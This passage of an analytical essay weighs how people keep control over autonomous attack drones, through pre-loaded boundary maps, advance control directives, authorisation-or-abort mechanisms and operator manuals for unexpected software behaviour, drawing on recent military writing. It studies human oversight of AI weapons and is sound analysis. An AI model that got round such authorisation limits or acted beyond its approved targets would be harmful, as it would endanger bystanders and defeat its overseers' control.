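The crew loads the map before launch, so a drone can change its behaviour at a boundary without a radio signal. It needs only a clock and a way to estimate its position, such as inertial navigation, which measures the drone's own movements and so still works when an enemy jams satellite signals. When a ceiling expires, the drone switches to its most restrictive mode until somebody loads a new ceiling.

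In this mission the drone would reach the edge of the town, fail to get approval because of the jamming and break off. The map would prevent a rash attack, but the launcher could still fire. If a reconnaissance flight found one district empty, the captain could reclassify that district and launch another drone with the new map, perhaps within the hour. An officer who badly wants the launcher destroyed may be too ready to believe that the district is empty. Carey's scheme discourages this somewhat, because the map records who drew each boundary and when.

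The farmland may be more dangerous than the town. Residents who left the town are probably on the roads across the farmland, where the drones may still attack on their own. The drones would be looking for launchers, not people, but a launcher could easily be driving among the residents' cars. Officers might also check the farmland less often because the map marks it as low-risk. An outdated map can therefore cause both misuse in the fields and disuse in the town.

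Navigation errors further complicate the boundaries. Suppose a drone's estimate of its position drifts by ten metres a minute without satellite signals. After 20 minutes the estimate could be 200 metres off, so planners would need a 200-metre margin around the town. If the town is one kilometre square, that margin nearly doubles the restricted area. The Lieber Institute article proposes withholding certification for autonomous attacks in areas where a drone's position is too uncertain. That is the right precaution, but under heavy jamming it would rule out autonomous attacks in many of the places where commanders most want them.

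The article describes no trial of these maps, but it points out that armed forces already use "kill boxes", areas that commanders open and close to attack at set times. Staffs can therefore manage such boundaries, but a pilot attacking in a kill box can often look at the ground before firing. The article also goes too far in calling human approval of each attack "effectively dead", since it says that drones on fibre-optic cables still allow it. If the captain had such a drone with enough cable to reach the launcher, a person could look at the street and decide whether to attack.

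### Deciding before the mission

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders settle much more than the boundaries in advance, by writing an "advance control directive" for a machine that will operate out of contact or too fast for people to follow. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, borrows the idea from medicine, where patients write advance care directives to tell doctors which treatments to give or withhold if they can no longer decide for themselves.

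The commander would prepare the document with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and people with operational experience. They would work through possible events in a simulator, slowing down fast ones and speeding up slow ones so everyone could follow. The document would list the machine's abilities and weaknesses, the conditions it needs, the missions it may carry out, the risks the commander accepts and who is responsible for what. During the mission, the machine would compare what its sensors detect with the planned scenarios and carry out the instructions for the one that fits. It would give the commander a record of its actions once communications resumed.

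If the captain's team had planned for a launcher entering a town, the drones might already have instructions to attack only if it stopped at least 200 metres from the nearest house. The captain could then spend the hour checking where the houses are instead of debating what risk to accept. An advance control directive has an advantage over a list of prohibitions because it can authorise an attack that a nervous officer would wrongly refuse, as well as forbid one that a hasty officer would wrongly order.

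The difficulty is the number of possible situations. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether civilians are nearby or friendly troops are in the town, produce 1,024 combinations. A simple rule can cover many of them at once. Forbidding any attack near civilians, for example, would settle half. The team will still miss some situations, especially those that involve a condition nobody thought to include, so the drones need a default for situations that match no scenario. Turning back by default will cause disuse when the departure from the plan is small, and following the closest scenario will cause misuse when the departure is large.

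A drone must also detect when events have departed from the plan, and its self-assessment may miss this. Devitt gives the example of recognition software that is 95 percent confident it has found an enemy truck when it has detected only cardboard cut-outs of wheels. The software would then follow its instructions for trucks perfectly, even though they do not apply.

Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives have a weak record in medicine. They have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but much research has failed to link them to better results on the most important outcomes. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few conversations are detailed enough to anticipate what happens. Devitt thinks the idea may suit machines better, because a team can restrict a machine to a few functions and it will not change its mind.

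That obedience can also be a weakness, because human subordinates can abandon a plan that no longer makes sense. Devitt cites the Battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster. Devitt presents advance control directives as a method for armed forces to develop, not one that a unit has tested. The less controversial proposed uses include rescuing trapped miners and disabling a ship with a smart torpedo, both of which involve fewer bystanders than operations in a town.

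### Human judgement and the cost of delay

Maps and advance control directives both let people make judgements earlier, when they have more time. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that close combat on the ground also needs human judgement at the moment of firing. In August 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

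The story is an odd argument for human judgement, since a person made the mistake despite having experienced soldiers and three sources that seemed to agree. The sources may not have been independent, because soldiers who expect an enemy are more likely to see one. Ramos accepts that software that combines sensor data and points out contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting the machine make the decision. A child crouching beside a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and in his view software can compare the image with patterns but cannot understand the scene as a soldier does.

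He makes an exception for uncluttered places such as the open ocean and high altitudes, where he thinks autonomous weapons may work, though the Patriot shoot-downs are a reason for caution even there. His argument is strongest when the target is a person whose intentions matter, and weaker when it is a rocket launcher, which has a recognisable shape. Even then, the captain also needs to know who is standing near the launcher.

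One argument for faster delegation is that human approval can be poor under pressure. The Lieber Institute article argues that an operator who approves a machine's targets within seconds is not exercising judgement at all. Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose the launcher is equally likely to fire at any moment in the next hour, and its rockets would kill six soldiers on average. Each ten minutes of delay then results in one soldier's death on average. Suppose also that attacking without further checks has a one-in-ten chance of killing 20 residents, which is an average of two deaths.

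A ten-minute check that catches 80 percent of those errors would save 1.6 residents on average, enough to justify the delay. A check that catches only 30 percent would save 0.6, which is too few. Cancelling an attack would sometimes let the launcher fire, but too rarely to change either result. The numbers are invented and count soldiers and residents equally, but the comparison gives the captain reason to ask how many errors a check would catch, as well as whether a person would carry it out. If jamming has frozen an officer's picture of the street, the officer's approval may add delay and very little safety.

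Burak Oktenli, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, would have a weapon pause before any attack that risks irreversible harm and abort if it received no authorisation in time. Low-risk actions, such as moving or collecting more data, could go ahead. A mechanism outside the AI would enforce this, so an enemy who fooled the AI still could not make it bypass the limit. This protects well against misuse. But if drones always abort without authorisation, an enemy can protect launchers by parking them among houses and jamming communications there, which gives the enemy a reason to endanger more residents.

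The case for faster delegation is therefore strongest when the danger is immediate, bystanders are few and people could add little in the time available, as when many missiles approach a ship at sea. In the captain's town, only the first condition is certain. Unless somebody can establish who is still there, Ramos has the better argument for this mission, although his own experience shows that the person deciding may be wrong too.

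### When a drone does something unexpected

Suppose the captain does send the drones, and one of them turns north before it reaches the town. It may have found a way around the jamming, or it may be lost. Major Greg Search, an Air Force test pilot, believes existing manuals would prepare an operator badly for this moment. Search (2026) writes in *A Rulebook for Surprises* that aircrews have learned to treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction. That makes sense for an autopilot, but an unexpected action by autonomous software may be a good solution that the operator did not consider. Operators who cancel everything they do not understand will lose much of the benefit of such software.

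Search proposes a single manual for all aircraft that use the same control software. It would rate tasks by how difficult they are for the software rather than for a person, and give estimates, based on simulations, of how reliably the software performs each one. He suggests that software trained for one type of mission in a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a new type of mission than to an area with a different shape. The town's irregular boundary could therefore cause trouble that no human pilot would expect.

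The manual would also account for how much attention the operator can spare. A person could perhaps supervise hundreds of drones patrolling fixed areas, but could land only one at a time with a joystick. A fighter pilot chasing an enemy might be able to send a command only once every five minutes, so the manual would rate tasks that need frequent commands as riskier for that pilot's drones.

Such a manual helps prevent disuse, but it could lead operators to excuse real faults. These invented figures show how the right response can change with the mission.

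| Where the drones fly | Useful surprises per 1,000 flights | Faulty surprises per 1,000 flights | Chance that a surprise is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open farmland | 50 | 5 | 91% |
| Town | 50 | 100 | 33% |

An operator who learned over farmland to let the system continue when it did something surprising would be wrong to do so two times out of three in the town. A good manual would give separate figures for each place, but the captain's unit probably has none for towns because it is approved only for open ground.

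The consequences of a surprise also matter. Search discusses aircraft whose software may one day do everything in flight except choose targets and fire weapons, so he is mainly defending unexpected flying. The captain's drones choose their own targets. A sensible rule would let them take an unexpected route if they stayed clear of other aircraft, but would never let them choose an unexpected target.

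Search's account of his own test flying is better evidence that operators need help telling a clever manoeuvre from a fault than that surprises are often useful, for which it is weak evidence. On the control software's first live flight in one of these aircraft, its task was to hold an altitude and speed inside a defined area. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search sent the aircraft onto a planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision. Air Combat Command, which prepares the Air Force's combat units, has drafted three volumes of operating manuals for these aircraft. Search has reviewed them and says operators still have no guidance on how to tell a clever manoeuvre from a fault.

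The aircraft belong to the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing drones to fly with crewed fighters. According to Search, the service's Experimental Operations Unit is beginning to give them to operators. D'Urso (2026), in *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield*, reports that the unit flew another drone, the MQ-28, with an F-15EX fighter at a 2026 exercise. The unit also tried operating the MQ-28 from a forward site for refuelling and rearming. This gives operators experience with the aircraft, but the unit's methods for teaching them when to overrule the software do not appear to be public. The Army's experience with Patriot suggests that a new manual will achieve little without expert coaching and time to practise.

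A larger trial, the Emerald Flag exercise, is about to begin. Its organisers could learn a great deal about operators' judgement by moving a boundary or jamming a link partway through a drone's flight, then counting both the good manoeuvres that operators cancelled and the bad ones they allowed. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, described the exercise as a new opportunity to test how the US Air Force's drones work with crewed aircraft. On 3 December, Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, reported that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s had flown from Nevada to Florida, and the Air Force confirmed that its drones were on their way to the exercise. The Air Force wants at least 500 such aircraft by 2032.
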